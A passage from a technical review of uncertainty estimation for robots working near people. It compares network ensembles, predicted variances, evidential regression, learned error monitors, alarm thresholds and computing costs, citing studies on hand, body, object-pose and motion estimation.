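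It is also unclear how much disagreement contributed to these flags. The entropy of the average includes both each member's uncertainty and the disagreement between members, and Jalayer and colleagues did not report the two separately. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) compared disagreement alone with the entropy of the average on simulated yes-or-no classifications. They ranked the cases by each measure and calculated the share of the ensemble's errors that fell in the top tenth. Disagreement alone caught a smaller share in all 40 settings, by 13 to 65 percentage points.

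Adding members made the gap larger. In the setting most favourable to disagreement, it grew from 13 points with three members to 57 with fifty. Averaging more members removes more of their individual errors, so most of the remaining errors are shared. The simulation used simple random noise rather than images, so it cannot show what happened with the hands. Even so, an engineer copying the hand study should test disagreement alone before using it in place of the study's entropy measure.

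### People whom a detector misses

The same difficulty arises with whole people, because software can compare boxes only where at least one detector has drawn one. In *GroupEnsemble*, Yang, Popović and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of object detectors on street scenes containing pedestrians, riders and six kinds of vehicle. The five members of their deep ensemble shared one image encoder, which extracts visual features, but had separately trained decoders, which turn the features into boxes. The software groups boxes that overlap strongly and have the same label, then averages the boxes in each group and uses their spread as the uncertainty of the object's location.

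One of the scores, Probabilistic Detection Quality, measures both whether detections are correct and whether their uncertainty is realistic. It rose from 9.4 for a single network to 19.3 for the ensemble, and from 9.5 to 17.5 in simulated fog. A design that needs less computation, which ran five sets of queries through one decoder with parts of it randomly switched off, scored 21.4, and 19.1 in fog. Part of these gains was automatic, because the single network gave no location uncertainty.

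The five-member ensemble was hardly better than the single network at finding objects, even in fog. Its average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, was 38.8, compared with 37.8 for the single network. Fog reduced the ensemble's score by about a third, to 26.4, compared with 26.1 for the single network. These scores cover all eight classes, so results for people alone could differ.

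The rule for combining boxes could also be dangerous on a robot. The software takes the highest confidence in a group of boxes and multiplies it by the fraction of members that found the object. If two of five members detect a crouching mechanic and the highest confidence is 0.9, the combined confidence is 0.36. A robot that ignored detections below 0.5 would ignore the mechanic. The rule makes sense on a benchmark, where a false detection lowers the score, but a robot should slow down when even one member finds a person nearby.

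*Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) proposes a safety system that treats a mismatch more cautiously. An orchard robot would run several detection methods on lidar and camera data, including one that looks for high-visibility vests. If one method found a person in the robot's row but the stereo cameras reported no hazard, the safety system would treat this as a possible fault in the stereo system.

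Another choice is whether to vary the detectors or the images. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) compares five different detectors on one image with a single detector on images from five cameras, placed 30 cm apart in a row. A second camera might capture a person hidden from the first by a narrow post, but any kind of person the single detector consistently misses would be missing from all five results.

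*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) trained a monitor to recognise images in which a detector has missed someone. The monitor compares the detector's internal features with those of a large general-purpose vision network and rejects the image if they do not match well. The detector found 64.3% of people across all images, and 84.5% across the images the monitor accepted, at a false positive rate of 5%. The method did much better than monitors that only look for unfamiliar images.

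This method also compares two networks, but it uses internal features instead of boxes, so it gives a value even when the detector has drawn no box. It is a promising complement to an ensemble, but it could not be the only safeguard, since the detector still missed about 15% of the people in the accepted images.

### Objects that a robot picks up

Disagreement has had its clearest practical success in grasping. To pick up a known object, a robot needs the object's position and orientation, together called its 6D pose. In *Fast Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Object Pose Estimation*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared two or three existing pose estimators for each object, a method they call FastUQ. The estimators differed in architecture, training images or both. All of them were trained only on computer-generated images, so every real photograph was somewhat unfamiliar.

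The software needs a single number for how far apart two poses are. FastUQ works best with the average distance between corresponding points on the object:

d = (1/n) Σ ‖(R₁x + t₁) − (R₂x + t₂)‖.

Here x is each of n points on a model of the object, R₁ and t₁ are the rotation and position from one network, and R₂ and t₂ are those from the other. Suppose two networks agree on the centre of a thin bottle 20 cm long but disagree about which end is the top, so their estimates point in opposite directions. Comparing only the positions would give zero, while the average distance over the n points is about 10 cm. With three networks, the software averages the distances for the three pairs.

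Shi and colleagues tested the disagreement measure on photographs of 28 toy grocery items. They compared it with pose error using rank correlation, which is 1 if sorting the poses by disagreement gives the same order as sorting them by error, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For one estimator, the correlation was 0.55 for disagreement, 0.45 for a method that samples positions from the network's heatmaps, and 0.26 for the network's own confidence score. Training a small network to weigh the differences raised the correlation only to 0.58 and required photographs with known poses.

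Adding a third network did not improve the correlation. For another of the networks, the correlation was 0.68 when its partner had a different architecture and different training images, 0.64 when only the training images differed, and 0.62 with all three networks. These differences are small compared with the reported variation of 0.14, so they do not show that three networks are worse than two, but they also don't justify adding a third.

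In the grasping test, a robot arm photographed a cluttered table from six viewpoints. The software chose the viewpoint with the lowest uncertainty, and the robot reached for the object using the pose estimated from that image. The same network always estimated the pose, so the methods differed only in which viewpoint they chose. Each method had 20 attempts, five with each of four objects. The robot achieved a stable grasp in 35% of attempts when it chose by confidence score, 25% when it chose by the heatmap method and 90% when it chose by disagreement. In the remaining 10% of attempts using disagreement, the object slipped from the gripper. With the other two methods, the gripper missed the object in at least half of the attempts.

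Twenty attempts is a small sample, but the difference between 7 and 18 successes is unlikely to be due to chance. A larger simulated test, with 125 scenes and 45 viewpoints per scene, gave a similar result. For one of the estimators, choosing the viewpoint by disagreement gave an average error of 3.5 cm, compared with 4.9 cm when choosing by confidence score. Always choosing the best viewpoint would have given 1.0 cm, so low disagreement often led to a view that was good but far from the best.

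FastUQ's number is useful for ranking images, but it does not measure how large the error is likely to be. Wursthorn, Hillemann and Ulrich (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Deep Ensembles for 6D Object Pose Estimation*, criticised it for this and tested whether an ordinary deep ensemble could do better. They trained ten copies of SurfEmb, a leading pose estimator, from different random weights. In SurfEmb, a detector first finds the object, then a network estimates which point on the object's surface each pixel shows, and a geometric algorithm calculates the pose from these matches.

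The calibration of the ensemble's spread was scored from 0% (worst possible) to 100% (perfect). On a set of industrial parts, the spread in the network's direct output scored 96%. The object's orientation scored 88.5% after the geometric algorithm and 79.6% after another step refined the pose. Its position scored only 65.2% after refinement, and 57.6% after a further correction with depth data. On a set of household objects, position scored 33.6% without depth data and 44.3% with it.

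In human pose estimation, triangulation or depth lookup follows the network. A spread that is realistic in pixels may be far too small or too large once these steps convert it to centimetres. Because the robot's speed depends on its distance from the person, the engineer should calculate each ensemble member's final position in space, then use those positions to compare the members and check the calibration.

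A good average score would still not be enough, because it can hide rare errors. Wursthorn and colleagues report that their score hardly changes if the spread is wrong in 0.01% of cases, and regard this as an advantage. For a camera that takes 30 images a second, 0.01% is about 11 images an hour. Wursthorn's tests, like Schlosser's, used annotated crops and so left out the detector's mistakes.

### Where a person will move next

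A robot that can forecast a person's movement could start slowing before a hand arrives. *DE-TGN* (Eltouny, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used an ensemble to forecast a worker's movements from the previous 0.4 seconds. The software produces a volume that the worker's body is likely to occupy, rather than a single future pose.

The ensemble has three networks with the same design and different starting weights. The software runs each network several times with different parts randomly switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and collects possible positions for each joint. It then fits an ellipsoid to each joint's positions. If the positions follow a normal distribution, an ellipsoid meant to contain 95% of them extends 2.8 standard deviations from its centre along each axis. For a wrist whose forecast positions have a standard deviation of 3 cm in the direction of reach and 1 cm sideways,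 the ellipsoid would extend 8.4 cm forwards and 2.8 cm to each side of its centre. The software joins neighbouring ellipsoids to cover the limbs.

One of the datasets records a worker collecting screws while a robot arm moves in the same space. For forecasts of up to two seconds, the ensemble's average error was 16.6 mm, compared with 17.4 to 18.2 mm for its members. On Human3.6M, a standard collection of recorded movements, the ensemble with dropout produced forecasts about 15% farther apart than those from one network with dropout. Eltouny and colleagues regard the greater variety as an advantage. However, the larger volume covered by more varied forecasts helps only if it contains the worker's real position more often, and they do not report how often it did. They leave the practical value of the volumes to future work.

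The accuracy figures also need to be read with care. On Human3.6M, errors one second ahead were between about 12 and 16 mm for most actions, while the best competing model in the same comparison averaged 77 mm. *Toward Reliable Human Pose Forecasting with Uncertainty* (Saadatnejad, Mirmohammadi and colleagues, 2023) reports errors ranging from 109 to 137 mm on the same dataset. Such a large gap may come partly from differences in how the studies prepare data and measure error. Saadatnejad and colleagues complain that inconsistent measures and test conditions are common in the field.

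A more basic problem with using spread between networks for forecasts is that the networks can agree even when the future motion is uncertain. Suppose a worker is equally likely to reach for a bin on the left or one on the right, and the movement so far gives no clue. Networks trained to minimise squared error will tend to forecast the point halfway between the bins. If they have all learned this well, they will agree, and the ellipsoid around their forecasts may contain neither bin. This uncertainty comes from the worker's freedom to choose, so it is data uncertainty, which a network has to be trained to express. An ellipsoid also represents two separate possibilities poorly.

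Saadatnejad and colleagues handle data uncertainty by training a network to estimate how its error grows with time for each joint. The estimated uncertainty was higher for joints far from the centre of the body, including the hands. For model uncertainty, they use another network to compress each movement in the training data into a short code, then sort the codes into clusters of similar movements. The software calculates the probability that each forecast belongs to each cluster. If no cluster clearly fits, the entropy of these probabilities is high and the software treats the forecast as doubtful.

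Researchers trained a forecaster only on walking, then tested it on recordings of both walking and sitting. They scored each uncertainty method by the probability that it gave a randomly chosen sitting movement higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen walking one. A clustering method scored 0.95, compared with 0.87 for an ensemble of three networks, 0.90 for an ensemble of five, and 0.92 for Monte Carlo dropout with ten runs. Clustering took about as long as the three-network ensemble, around 6 milliseconds, and needed only one trained forecaster.

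Like the hand study, this tests how well the method recognises unfamiliar input. Saadatnejad and colleagues also compared four forecasting methods on a familiar dataset and an unfamiliar one. All four had higher uncertainty on the unfamiliar dataset, but three of them had a lower average error there, though not always by much. Clustering would also miss a wrong forecast that looks like an ordinary movement. If the software forecasts that a worker will keep walking and the worker instead turns towards the robot, the forecast still fits the walking cluster.

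### Choosing a path through a crowd

A mobile robot can use an ensemble to judge its own next move. For their crowd-navigation system, Sun and colleagues trained three networks to predict the risk of moving to a given point. The networks learned from 39,653 simulated examples, which a rule-based planner had labelled with risks calculated from factors such as the distance to obstacles and the directions in which people were walking. The robot discards a possible next point if the networks disagree too much about its risk. It then discards points whose risk could be high in the worst case and heads for the safest point left.

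The researchers tested the system in simulated crowds of 5 to 30 people, with 100 runs in each of four settings. When people made way for the robot, it reached its goal in 98% of runs in open space and 93% with a fixed obstacle. When people ignored it, the figures were 81% and 80%. The rule-based planner that had supplied the labels succeeded in 93%, 89%, 74% and 71% of runs, in the same order. The learned system did better in every setting but took slightly longer on average.

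Sun and colleagues did not report runs without the disagreement filter, so the improvement may have come from the learned risk estimates or the second filter instead. All three networks also learned from labels based on one planner's rules, so they can share a mistake in those rules without disagreeing. In a real trial, the robot crossed a room while seven people moved around it. This shows that the system can run on a physical robot, but the trial was too small to measure its safety.

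### Which results apply to a person near a robot?

The need for suitable training images is the finding from these studies that generalizes most clearly. The hand ensembles trained on images of people near robots outlined hands better and flagged more of the unfamiliar scenes. An ensemble therefore cannot replace photographs from workplaces like the robot's own, because without them both its estimates and its warnings become less reliable.

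The success in grasping applies much less well to moving hands. The grasping robot had six views of a stationary object and only had to choose the best one, without deciding whether that view was reliable enough to use. A robot near a moving hand has to make that decision for every image, so it needs a threshold as well as a ranking.

Choosing the view with the least disagreement could be dangerous. Suppose one camera shows a hand near the robot, and the networks differ slightly about its position. A pallet blocks a second camera, and all the networks agree that its image contains no hand. A robot that relied on the second view because it had less disagreement would ignore the hand. To protect people, the robot has to act on the nearest plausible hand position from any camera.

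The consequences of a mistake also differ. Two of the robot's 20 grasps slipped, and it could have tried again. Schlosser's ensemble accepted wrong wrist positions at about the same rate, but a robot that moves at full speed because it has misjudged where a worker's wrist is may injure the worker before it can correct the error.

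## Is an ensemble better than one network that reports its own doubt?

An ensemble runs several networks on every image, whereas methods that estimate the uncertainty of a single network's output usually need less computing. Some of these methods can also detect uncertainty that an ensemble would miss, for example when a wrist is hidden and every member predicts the same position for it. Their main weakness is that the uncertainty estimate often comes from the same network that made the mistake. Researchers have tested several of these methods on images of people, but have seldom compared them with an ensemble on the same images.

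### How the alternatives produce a warning

The method that adds the least computing, almost none, trains the network to output a variance with each position, using a penalty like the one Lakshminarayanan and colleagues applied to ensemble members. But in *POCO*, Dwivedi, Schmid and colleagues (2024) found that this plain variance did not follow the error well in networks that estimate a three-dimensional body from one image. They point out that the method assumes the same shape of error distribution for every image, which fails when the training images come from several collections. The part of the network that predicts the variance also does not use the estimated pose, so its output cannot reflect whether that pose is plausible for the image. They instead give this part the estimated pose and let the error distribution vary with the image. The resulting uncertainty followed the error more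 closely and still needed only one run of the network.

Monte Carlo dropout treats the spread between one network's randomised runs as model uncertainty. Eltouny and colleagues combined it with an ensemble. If only the last few layers use dropout, the software can run the earlier layers once and repeat only the last few.

Evidential regression tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single run. For each coordinate, the network outputs its estimate μ and three further numbers, ν, α and β. The software then calculates

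data uncertainty = β/(α − 1),  model uncertainty = β/(ν(α − 1)).

If α is 3, β is 200 and ν is 4, the data uncertainty is a variance of 100, or a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and the model uncertainty is a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The number ν acts like a count of the evidence that supports the estimate. Training penalises the network for large ν and α when its estimate is wrong, but only on the training images, so nothing ensures that ν will be small for an unfamiliar image.

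Software can also run an unchanged network on several altered copies of the image, for example mirrored, rotated or slightly enlarged. It then maps the resulting positions back onto the original image and measures their spread. This works with any estimator, but four copies need about four times the computing of one. Schlosser objects to relying on one architecture and to altering the image, since the alteration is itself a form of noise that a safety system should try to limit.

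Gradient-based scores measure how much the output would change if the network's weights changed slightly. In the two-weight model from earlier, the output for the unfamiliar input (1, 2) depends strongly on w₂, which training never adjusted, so the score would be high. An ensemble detects the same problem by training several models with different values of w₂. The gradient method needs only one model and a compressed record of which combinations of weights the training data determined.

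Thumm and colleagues detect out-of-distribution inputs with a score of this type, called sketched Lanczos uncertainty, which does not require retraining the pose network. Their software calculates the score for only one of the two camera images, so it could miss a problem confined to the other. Because the score is designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs, it may also stay low when the network makes a mistake on a familiar one.

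### Overconfidence in tests on people

Bramlage, Karg and Curio (2023) compared two of these approaches in *Plausible Uncertainties for Human Pose Regression*. One network predicted a variance and used dropout, running its last three layers 50 times, and the other used evidential regression. They trained both networks on four collections of images of people.

Both methods were overconfident. On COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, the calibration error of the data uncertainty was 0.195 for the predicted variance and 0.204 for evidential regression. Calibration error is the average gap between the share of positions an interval should contain and the share it does contain. With a gap of 0.2, an interval meant to contain 80% of the positions might contain only 60%. Versions that modelled horizontal and vertical errors together had calibration errors of only 0.014 and 0.065.

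The researchers then recalibrated the methods by rescaling the predicted intervals to match actual errors on annotated images. The calibration errors of the simpler versions fell to 0.033 and 0.025. Recalibration makes the intervals realistic on average, but it rescales all horizontal wrist intervals at a given confidence level by the same factor, so a wrong wrist position with an unusually small variance will still look more reliable than the others. It also needs annotated images, which a robot maker would have to collect in workplaces like the robot's own.

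The networks located about 65% of keypoints correctly on street scenes they had not trained on, compared with 89% on COCO. The calibration error of dropout's model uncertainty on these scenes was 0.115 before recalibration, almost four times its value on COCO. The error for evidential regression rose only slightly, from 0.054 on COCO to 0.060.

The uncertainties tended to rise with the error. On COCO, the correlation with error was 0.87 for evidential regression's data uncertainty and 0.67 for the simple predicted variance. For model uncertainty, it was 0.62 with evidential regression and 0.55 with dropout, although dropout reached 0.92 in the version that modelled both directions together.

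Bramlage and colleagues also covered people's wrists with white, grey or blurred patches. A larger patch should mainly increase data uncertainty. Evidential regression's data uncertainty rose as expected, but its model uncertainty rose by the same proportion, probably because model uncertainty in the formulas is data uncertainty divided by ν, so the two rise together unless ν changes. An engineer who sees the higher model uncertainty could wrongly conclude that the network needs more training images when the workplace needs another camera.

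In *Uncertainty-Assisted Image-Processing for Human-Robot Close Collaboration*, Sajedi, Liu and colleagues (2022) also used a Bayesian network to detect people working close to a robot, and trained additional networks to refine its output. On a benchmark of hand images, their method increased the overlap between predicted and true areas by 4.7%. This gain in accuracy does not show how many wrong outlines could have been detected from the uncertainty.

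### A network that predicts the size of its error

When engineers set the distance a robot must keep from a person, they have to add the largest error an accepted keypoint position could have. Schlosser's ensemble only accepts or rejects a keypoint, so he also trained single networks to output an upper bound on each keypoint's error. This bound defines a circle that should contain the true position.

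The most successful version predicts a horizontal and a vertical standard deviation, σₓ and σᵧ, and calculates the bound as

r = √((3σₓ)² + (3σᵧ)²).

Heatmaps are 64 cells wide and high. If both standard deviations are 1 cell, the bound is 4.2 cells. The table compares this version with three others on the MPII test images.

| How the network obtains the bound | True position within the bound | Average bound, in cells |
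|---|---|---|
| From the height of the heatmap's peak | 73.8% | 1.9 |
| By predicting the error directly | 79.5% | 2.4 |
| From predicted standard deviations | 94.7% | 4.4 |
| From standard deviations, in a larger network trained on the whole heatmap | 97.7% | 8.8 |

The networks that predicted the error directly tended to give nearly the same small bound for every keypoint, even when the error was large. Bounds based on predicted standard deviations usually grew with the error.

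The average PCKh limit on these images was 3.2 cells. If that corresponds to 9 cm, as it did for the head in the earlier example, the average bound of 4.4 cells is about 12 cm. Adding 12 cm to the safety distance would be practical, but 5.3% of keypoints were outside their bounds. If the errors had followed the predicted normal distributions, at most about 0.3% would have been outside. Part of the difference comes from keypoints with almost empty heatmaps, which Schlosser counted as failures, but the result also fits the overconfidence that Bramlage and colleagues found.

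He then added noise to the test images. The average bound grew from 4.1 cells without noise to 11.5 cells under the strongest noise, or from about 12 cm to 32 cm on the same scale. More than half of the keypoints were still within their bounds, whereas the ensemble accepted fewer than 20% as correct positions under much weaker noise. But the share of keypoints outside their bounds also rose noticeably, while the ensemble's false keypoints remained rare.

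The wrist hidden behind a carried box caused a similar problem. The network gave this wrist a much larger bound than the visible keypoints, as it should, but the bound was still too small to include every place the wrist could have been.

### A second network that judges the first

A monitor can be a separate network that learns to recognise another network's mistakes. Gupta and Carlone (2020), in *Online Monitoring for Neural Network Based Monocular Pedestrian Pose Estimation*, built one for GraphCMR, which estimates the three-dimensional shape and pose of a person's body. Their monitor, ATOM, predicts the size of several kinds of error from the image in greyscale, the outline of the estimated body, its joint positions and the estimated camera settings.

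ATOM was trained on half of the images that other researchers use to test GraphCMR, and many of the estimated bodies were randomly distorted to produce additional mistakes. Adding these distorted bodies raised the correlation between predicted and actual quality from 0.46 to 0.75 on PedX, a collection of street scenes that ATOM had not trained on.

On indoor recordings, ATOM's predicted errors correlated with the actual joint errors at 0.67. Simpler checks, such as comparing the body's outline with edges in the image or looking for implausible movements between images, reached only 0.17 to 0.19. Discarding the 20% of bodies with the worst predicted errors reduced the average joint error by 11.1% and the largest by 70%. On PedX, the average overlap between the estimated and true outlines improved by only 3.4%, but the worst overlap more than doubled. The monitor was therefore most useful for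 removing gross errors, which are also the most dangerous for a robot.

Gupta and Carlone argue that using one unreliable network to check another need not be circular, because the second can have an easier task and more training data. They tested this with Mask R-CNN, an existing network that outlines people in flat images. Annotators can draw such outlines by hand, but accurate three-dimensional bodies are hard to label. Comparing Mask R-CNN's outlines with GraphCMR's gave a correlation of 0.80 on PedX, slightly better than ATOM's. But this check did not remove the worst PedX errors, and it took 1.25 seconds per image, compared with 8.6 milliseconds for ATOM on a laptop graphics processor.

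A monitor needs annotated examples of mistakes to learn to recognize them. If the robot maker replaces the pose network, the new network will make different mistakes, and the monitor may need retraining. The monitor also checks only bodies that the pose network has produced, so it doesn't help when the system misses a person entirely. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor addresses that problem by comparing features of the whole image.

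### Direct comparisons when conditions change

Such comparisons usually refer to a 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, in which deep ensembles outperformed another approximate Bayesian method on altered data. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* followed the same protocol in 2026 to compare image classifiers of one design on ordinary photographs from CIFAR-10, heavily corrupted versions of them, and pictures of house numbers, a type of image that none of the networks was trained on. BatchEnsemble needs fewer computing resources than an ordinary ensemble because its members share most of their weights. In the last column, 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect.

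| Method | Accuracy, corrupted | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, corrupted | Recognising unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.893 |
| Dropout | 57.8% | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.884 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.924 |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 0.032 | 0.308 | 0.888 |

The deep ensemble was the best calibrated and the best at recognising unfamiliar images. Dropout came second in calibration but was no better than a single network at recognising unfamiliar images. Even the deep ensemble was poorly calibrated on corrupted images, where its confidence differed from its accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average, so its calibration on clean images is a poor guide to its calibration on corrupted ones.

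*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) found the same pattern in networks that estimate quantities, as pose networks do. It used seven engineering datasets and made the test data progressively less like the training data. On familiar data, the intervals from deep ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian network contained the correct value in 96% of cases on average. This share fell under moderate changes and collapsed under severe ones. Under the most severe change, every method that had to answer every case missed its target.

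A clear ranking on photographs may not carry over to other data. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested regression on tables of numbers and found no clear difference in calibration between BatchEnsemble, deep ensembles and dropout when the data changed, although the deep ensemble's model uncertainty rose the most. In Saadatnejad and colleagues' tests on human motion, dropout did slightly better than an ensemble of five. Comparisons are also difficult because the methods express uncertainty in different forms, such as a variance or a set of possible answers. According to *probly* (2026), a review and benchmark of uncertainty methods, earlier benchmarks each covered only one form.

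Schlosser's test on MPII is still the comparison closest to a robot's task, and there a threshold on one network's heatmaps did almost as well as two networks. Bramlage and colleagues did not include an ensemble. The advantage of ensembles under changed conditions is therefore well supported for classifying photographs, but plausible and largely untested for locating wrists.

### What the extra networks cost

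An ensemble of K networks of the same size needs K times the computing of one network. If the networks run in sequence, the delay is also K times as long. At 13 milliseconds per network, three networks take 39 milliseconds, during which a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 7.8 cm. Five networks take 65 milliseconds, and the hand travels 13 cm. A robot that needs 30 results a second has about 33 milliseconds for each, which is enough to run two of these networks in sequence but not three.

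Running the members in parallel on separate processors avoids most of the added delay, but it needs K times the hardware and about K times the energy, which matters on a battery-powered robot. The software also has to wait for the slowest member. Running them in parallel on one processor saves less time, because the members share its memory and arithmetic units.

An ensemble can run fast enough for a robot if its networks are small. Jones and colleagues controlled a laboratory arm with 15 such networks. With a large pose network such as Sapiens, which processes 3.3 images a second, even a second member would be hard to justify on a robot. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which uses evidential learning to plan a robot's path, is therefore too general in rejecting ensembles and dropout because repeated runs are too slow for real-time robotics.

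An ensemble's running time depends heavily on the network and its software. *HERON* (2026) describes a network that predicts which places a mobile robot's arm can reach. On the Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer that many robots carry, the original network took 872 milliseconds per run. Storing numbers at lower precision and merging steps of the calculation reduced this to 146 milliseconds with no measurable loss of accuracy, and lowering the precision further reduced it to 115 milliseconds with a slight loss. Running five copies of the fastest version one after another would take 575 milliseconds, which is less than one run of the original but far too long near a moving hand.

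The choice of architecture can affect running time as much as the number of members. In *Reliability-Adaptive Multimodal Relative Pose Tracking for Underwater Leader-Follower Robots* (2026), three networks for the same tracking task took 6.5, 17.6 and 47.5 milliseconds on this computer. Two of the 17.6-millisecond networks run in sequence would be faster than the slowest network alone. The differences were much smaller on other hardware, so an engineer should time the complete ensemble on the robot's own computer instead of scaling up figures from a workstation.

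Single-network methods can also be slow. In Bramlage and colleagues' tests, dropout made the system up to three times slower than evidential regression, even though only the last layers ran repeatedly. In Thumm and colleagues' system, the gradient-based monitor takes 36 milliseconds and the pose network takes 13. Running both in sequence takes 49 milliseconds, 10 more than an ensemble of three such pose networks.

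### Cheaper ensembles and what they lose

The simplest way to save computation is for the members to share their early layers. If these layers account for 80% of the computation, five members with separate final layers need 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 times as much computation as one network, instead of five times. However, members that share early layers give only a weak warning when an image is unfamiliar.

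In BatchEnsemble, the members share one table of weights, W, in every layer, and each member has its own two short lists of numbers, r and s. The member multiplies the weight in row a and column b by rₐ and s_b. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate members would need 4 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1.008 million. It can process all the members in one batch, which suits a graphics processor, but each member still has to compute every layer, so BatchEnsemble saves more memory than arithmetic.

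*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* proves that this design can reach only a tiny fraction of the weight combinations that separate networks can. In its tests, on a measure of disagreement related to mutual information, the deep ensemble scored 0.176 on corrupted photographs and 0.277 on the unfamiliar house numbers, while BatchEnsemble scored 0.008 and 0.010. A robot relying on BatchEnsemble's disagreement would hardly ever get a warning. The inventors of BatchEnsemble reported better results with wider networks and much longer training, but they did not measure disagreement, and the 2026 paper attributes much of their gain to the larger networks.

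*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tested two further designs alongside BatchEnsemble. A masked ensemble gives each member a fixed subset of one network's connections. Subsets that overlap less make the members more different, but leave each with less of the network. A packed ensemble divides each layer's channels into groups that run in parallel, so one network contains several narrower ones. These narrow members can learn different things, but each has less capacity than a full network and may make more mistakes. If a robot rejects a keypoint whenever two members disagree, those mistakes would cause more false alarms.

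Distillation, which Aharon and colleagues used in work on animals, trains one network to reproduce an ensemble's combined output. The robot then runs only that network, and the extra computation happens during training. This loses the disagreement between members, but engineers could also train the network to predict how large it would have been. That prediction would be another learned uncertainty, and on unfamiliar images it could be wrong for the same reasons as a predicted variance.

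### When each method makes sense

One of Schlosser's two reasons for preferring an ensemble is that it needs only the coordinates from each network, so an engineer can use bought estimators without access to their weights or internal values. Without that access, the engineer can't use predicted variance, dropout, evidential regression or gradient-based scores unless the supplier provides them. The engineer can still use altered images or a separate monitor, which can also work from the image and the estimated positions.

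His other reason is that no single network should decide whether a result is reliable. This is a strong objection to methods where one network supplies both the position and its uncertainty, but a weaker one to methods with a separate monitor. The pose network can get a wrist position wrong, but the error goes undetected only if the monitor also fails to flag it, so two networks have to fail, as in an ensemble. An ensemble can also have single points of failure outside its members, such as the detector that crops the image or the software that compares the positions.

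An ensemble is the natural choice for a company that buys two different pose estimators and has enough computing power to run both. It requires no training, and the suppliers have probably used different architectures and at least partly different images. A company that can retrain its estimator but has only one small computer would do better to start with a predicted variance or evidential regression and recalibrate it on images from its own workplaces. The calibration is likely to fail when the workplace changes, and the company could use a gradient-based score to detect that if the delay is acceptable. A monitor like ATOM becomes attractive once the company has collected many annotated failures.

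The methods can also be combined. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' original recipe, every member predicts a variance, which can reveal a hidden wrist even when the members agree about its position. Two such members would take 26 milliseconds in sequence at the speed assumed above. Using the same time for a third member that outputs only coordinates would probably help less with hidden limbs, because its output would still be a guess from the same pixels.

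## When should disagreement stop the robot, and what can the robot do instead?

The simplest approach is to stop the robot whenever the ensemble's networks disagree by more than a fixed limit. A low limit catches more errors but also causes unnecessary stops, which can be frequent when a camera takes 25 images a second. Most alternatives respond to uncertainty about a person's position by keeping the robot farther away or slowing it down, so that it stops only when the person might be too close.

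### Choosing the threshold

An engineer chooses the limit, or threshold, using annotated images that none of the networks trained on (held-out data). Suppose these images contain 10,000 wrist positions, of which 1,000 are wrong. With a threshold of 30 pixels, the software rejects 600 errors and 200 correct positions, so it misses 400 errors. With a threshold of 15 pixels, it rejects 800 errors and 1,000 correct positions, which halves the missed errors but causes five times as many false alarms.

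A risk-coverage curve shows this tradeoff for every possible threshold. Coverage is the share of positions that the software accepts, and risk is the share of accepted positions that are wrong. In the example, the looser threshold gives 92% coverage and 4.3% risk, and the stricter one gives 82% coverage and 2.4% risk. Adding a second hourglass network to Schlosser's main pair reduced coverage from 87.8% to 83.3% and risk from 6.9% to 5.0%.

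Some engineers set the threshold without examples of errors. Thumm and colleagues chose thresholds that about 10% of their calibration data would exceed. Jones and colleagues tried thresholds above 90%, 95% and 99% of the disagreement values from their successful runs. This method fixes the false alarm rate on familiar data but doesn't show how many errors the robot will miss, which depends on how high the disagreement is when the networks are wrong. The best threshold also varied with the task. In Jones and colleagues' tests, the robot lifted objects most reliably with the loosest threshold and inserted vials into a rack most reliably with the strictest.

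Held-out images can also make a threshold look better tested than it is. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, tested stopping rules on recordings of pedestrians. They set the system's parameters on the first half of each recording and tested it only on people who first appeared in the second half. Because neighbouring images are so similar, they calculated their error margins from 10-second blocks instead of single images. An hour of video at 25 images a second contains 90,000 images but only 360 such blocks, so an engineer who treats each image as a separate test will be far too sure of the result.

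### How often would the alarm sound?

Researchers often summarise a warning system by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect system gives 1, but a robot may not be able to use the alarm even when the AUROC is high.

Suppose the AUROC is 0.99, and the scores of good and bad images follow normal distributions with the same spread. A threshold that rejects 1% of the good images then catches 83% of the bad ones. At 25 images a second, this causes about 900 false alarms an hour, or one every four seconds on average. If one image in 10,000 contains a serious error, there are nine such errors an hour, and the alarm catches seven or eight of them, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The AUROC would still be 0.99 if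 half of all images were bad, because it does not depend on how common errors are.

A monitor's score depends on which bad cases the researchers chose. Thumm and colleagues' image monitor had an AUROC of 0.9976 when the unfamiliar images came from a dataset of tigers, but a tiger is much easier to recognise than a familiar-looking worker whose wrist the network has misplaced by 30 cm. A second monitor, which checks the sequence of poses, scored 0.9858 at recognising sequences in shuffled order. On ordinary test recordings of people, the complete system accepted only 74.7% of its new motion predictions. The rejected predictions would add up to about 15 minutes of every hour, although the system can fill short gaps with its earlier forecasts.

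The more keypoints a robot checks, the more often at least one will be rejected. Schlosser's two-network ensemble rejected 12.2% of keypoints, and a body in the MPII dataset has 16. If rejections were independent, all 16 would pass in only 0.878¹⁶, or 12.5%, of images, so a robot that stopped for any rejected keypoint would stop in about 87% of images.

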